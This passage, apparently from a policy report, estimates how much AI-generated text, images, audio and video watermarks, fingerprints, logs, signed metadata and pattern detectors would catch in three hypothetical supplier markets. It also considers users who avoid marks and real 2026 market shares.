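The choice is harder for images. Of 1,000 pictures in market C, 300 are AI-made. Watermarks find 81 of these and flag almost no real photographs. The pattern detector finds 210 but also flags 210 real photographs, so only half the pictures it flags are AI-made. In market A, watermarks find 257, so the pattern detector both finds fewer AI-made pictures and flags more real photographs.

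The 70% may be too low for the best image detectors. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called FOX scored 99.8% on the old Stable Diffusion 1.3, 89.3% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 76.3% on GPT-Image-2, none of which were in its training data. But images that have been through social media are harder to classify. *REALIS* (2026) measured how well detectors separate real pictures from generated ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing, and found that distorting the pictures lowered the average score from 0.79 to 0.60.

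Even in a market with only two suppliers, an image detector trained on one supplier's output can fail on the other's. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on scientific figures made by Google's and OpenAI's models. Detectors trained on Google's figures were 83.3% accurate on Google's and 48.7% on OpenAI's. Those trained on OpenAI's figures were 87.5% accurate on OpenAI's and 26.1% on Google's. Most detectors did better when trained on both.

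#### Naming the company

The table covers only whether AI made something. Pattern detectors do depend on market structure when they are used to identify whose model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 almost always recognised text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but recognised only about a third of the texts from other companies. If those three were the only providers in A and B, and none of them supplied C, Fable 5.2 would be right about 97% of the time in A, 80% in B and 35% in C.

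In all three markets, a watermark or signature normally identifies the provider if it is found, and so do logs. A provider could also record which account produced each item, although *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that this requires cooperation from services in different countries.

#### Running two schemes together

A provider could both watermark its images and log their fingerprints. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested both methods on the same altered copies.

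| Medium | Watermark recovered | Fingerprint matched | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 54% to 64% | 92% |

On images, the watermark survived added text and noise better, while the fingerprint survived small rotations and padding. Neither survived screenshots or large crops. Logging helps most for audio, where the fingerprint found nearly three times as much AI-generated audio as the watermark.

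A provider that uses both watermarks and fingerprints must take the fingerprint after it adds the watermark. With one standard fingerprinting method, 62% of watermarked images no longer matched the fingerprint of their unmarked original.

At these image rates, a second scheme raises coverage from 59% to 66% in A, but only from 19% to 21% in C. If every host in C added a watermark instead, coverage would reach 28% with one scheme. Where most content has no mark, recruiting more suppliers raises coverage more than asking the cooperative ones to add a second scheme.

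### People who avoid marks

Suppose 60% of the people who want no watermark switch to tools that don't add one, and the rest carry on as before. Watermarks then cover 34% of the whole group's content in A, 28% in B and 11% in C. If this group made all the AI items in the pool, the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made is 22% in A and 24% in B.

A's lead over B has shrunk from 16 percentage points to 6. A leads because fewer of its users happen to be on unmarked tools, but this doesn't affect people who look for an unmarked tool. The suppliers' marking affects only the 40% who stay, so the gap shrinks to 40% of its former size. If everyone who wanted no mark moved, there would be no gap.

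The calculation assumes that people move equally readily in both markets, which probably makes B look better relative to A than it should. In B, half of the hosts' output is unmarked, so people may be able to avoid a watermark just by opening another website. In A, they have to install a model and own a computer that can run it. If that deters half of those who would otherwise have moved, only 30% leave and coverage of their content in A is 60%, more than twice B's 28%. The convenience of unmarked tools may therefore matter more than their market share.

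Convenience also strengthens the case for requiring hosts to mark their output. If all of B's hosts did so and the share of people who left stayed at 60%, coverage of these people's content would rise only from 28% to 31%. If losing the easy option of an unmarked host also cut the share who left to 40%, coverage would be 46%.

The other schemes do no better against people who move. Logs would find 30% of their content in A, 22% in B and 8% in C. Signed metadata would find 38%, 31% and 12% if everyone who stayed left the record in the file. But a screenshot removes the record, so the real figures are probably close to zero.

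Changing supplier doesn't help people avoid a pattern detector, but reworking the text does. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that detection fell to near zero when AI-written abstracts were run through software meant to make them read as human. If 60% of the people avoiding detection used such software, a detector that caught 97% of the rest would find 39% of the whole group's text in all three markets. In the same tests, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that AI had only edited, as typical guidelines allow. A person who openly uses AI to polish a paper may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who tries to hide that AI wrote it.

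### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the largest provider makes 50% of all AI content in market A, 30% in B and 5% in C, and initially watermarks everything it makes. The table shows watermark coverage after each of three changes. When local use doubles, the other suppliers' shares shrink in proportion.

| Change | Market A | Market B | Market C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 70% | 27% |
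| The largest provider stops marking | 41% | 43% | 23% |
| All hosts mark their output | 86% | 77% | 41% |
| Local use doubles | 81% | 57% | 15% |

For watermarks, coverage in A and B depends most on the largest provider. When that provider stops marking its output, coverage in A, the most concentrated market, falls from the best of the three to slightly below B's. In C no single provider matters much, and a rule for hosts raises coverage more than any other change in the table. Enforcing a duty on C's providers would help even more. If all of them marked their output, coverage would rise from 27% to about 50%, and if the hosts did too, it would reach 63%.

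The same three changes affect signed metadata in the same proportions, but having platforms read every record would matter more than any of them. It would double the share found after posting, to 95% in A, 78% in B and 30% in C. In C, making all the hosts sign would raise the share only from 15% to 23%.

Logs depend even more on the largest provider. If it stopped logging, the share found would fall from 76% to 36% in A and from 56% to 32% in B. A rule requiring hosts to mark their output would not increase the share that logs find, because the hosts would still store nothing. In C, growth in local use reduces the share found the most, from 20% to 11%.

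None of the three changes affects a pattern detector directly. Its weak point is text from models that people have fine-tuned to write like a particular author. Pangram detected 3% of such text. If a tenth of the local text in C came from these models, the detector would find 94% of all AI text instead of 97%, and about 91% if local use doubled. An image detector is more sensitive to which company leads the market. Based on the *AIGI-26* figures, AI images would be much harder to detect if a market moved from GPT-Image 2 to Nano Banana 2, even with the same number of suppliers.

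### Real media in 2026

The supply of chatbot text resembles market A's, with about 88% of website visits going to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But the largest provider marks text only in the EU, as in the first change above, and detectors miss about half of the marks. The earlier estimate of 21% coverage is lower than market C's. In the EU, where all three providers now mark their text, the same assumptions give about 44% coverage.

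Text that companies generate through their own software looks more like C, because hosted open-weight models account for a large share of OpenRouter traffic, and both OpenAI and Mistral leave the watermark off by default for these customers. For a product description or customer service email in long English prose, a pattern detector is probably the best option.

Images come closest to B. By the earlier rough estimate, Google and OpenAI together make 80% of AI images. If they mark everything and nobody else marks anything, a 90% detection rate gives 72% coverage.

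Developers who buy images through an API spread their requests more widely. *Image Model Rankings* by MuAPI, which resells access to image models, lists about 44,000 requests for its nine most popular models. Google had 36% of these, OpenAI 27%, ByteDance 24% and the open-weight FLUX models 13%. The sample is small and covers one reseller, but the split resembles B. The venture capital firm a16z reports in *The State of Generative Media 2026* that developers tend to choose cheap, fast models like FLUX for product thumbnails and pay for Nano Banana Pro for advertising campaigns. Thumbnails are therefore more likely than advertisements to come from a host that adds no mark.

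The image market may have looked more like C three years ago. Elite Content Marketer's *AI Image Generation Statistics* reports a 2023 estimate by Everypixel Journal that implies about 75% of AI images came from open models. Everypixel applied Midjourney's growth trend to Stable Diffusion models on three sharing sites, so the figure could be far off. If it is roughly right, image supply became much more concentrated within three years and could become less concentrated again just as quickly.

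Labels on social media can be roughly compared with the posted-metadata row of the main table. In 2025 the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results and on 23% of the few examples it found on Instagram. The TikTok figure is close to market A's 48%, but people who post on TikTok can also add labels themselves, so the match doesn't mean that TikTok's AI images come from a market like A.

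Video and voice have no usable market share data, so neither can be matched to an example market. The difference in how well their marks survive alteration may matter more than market shares. With the open watermarks tested above, coverage in a market like B would be 71% for altered video and 19% for altered audio.

Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery falls outside C because it comes mostly from modified open-weight models. If 90% of it were made on people's own computers and the other 10% came from providers that mark everything, watermarks would identify 9% of it. Of the four schemes, only pattern detectors could identify the rest, but the detectors tested in *REALIS* did little better than guessing on distorted images.
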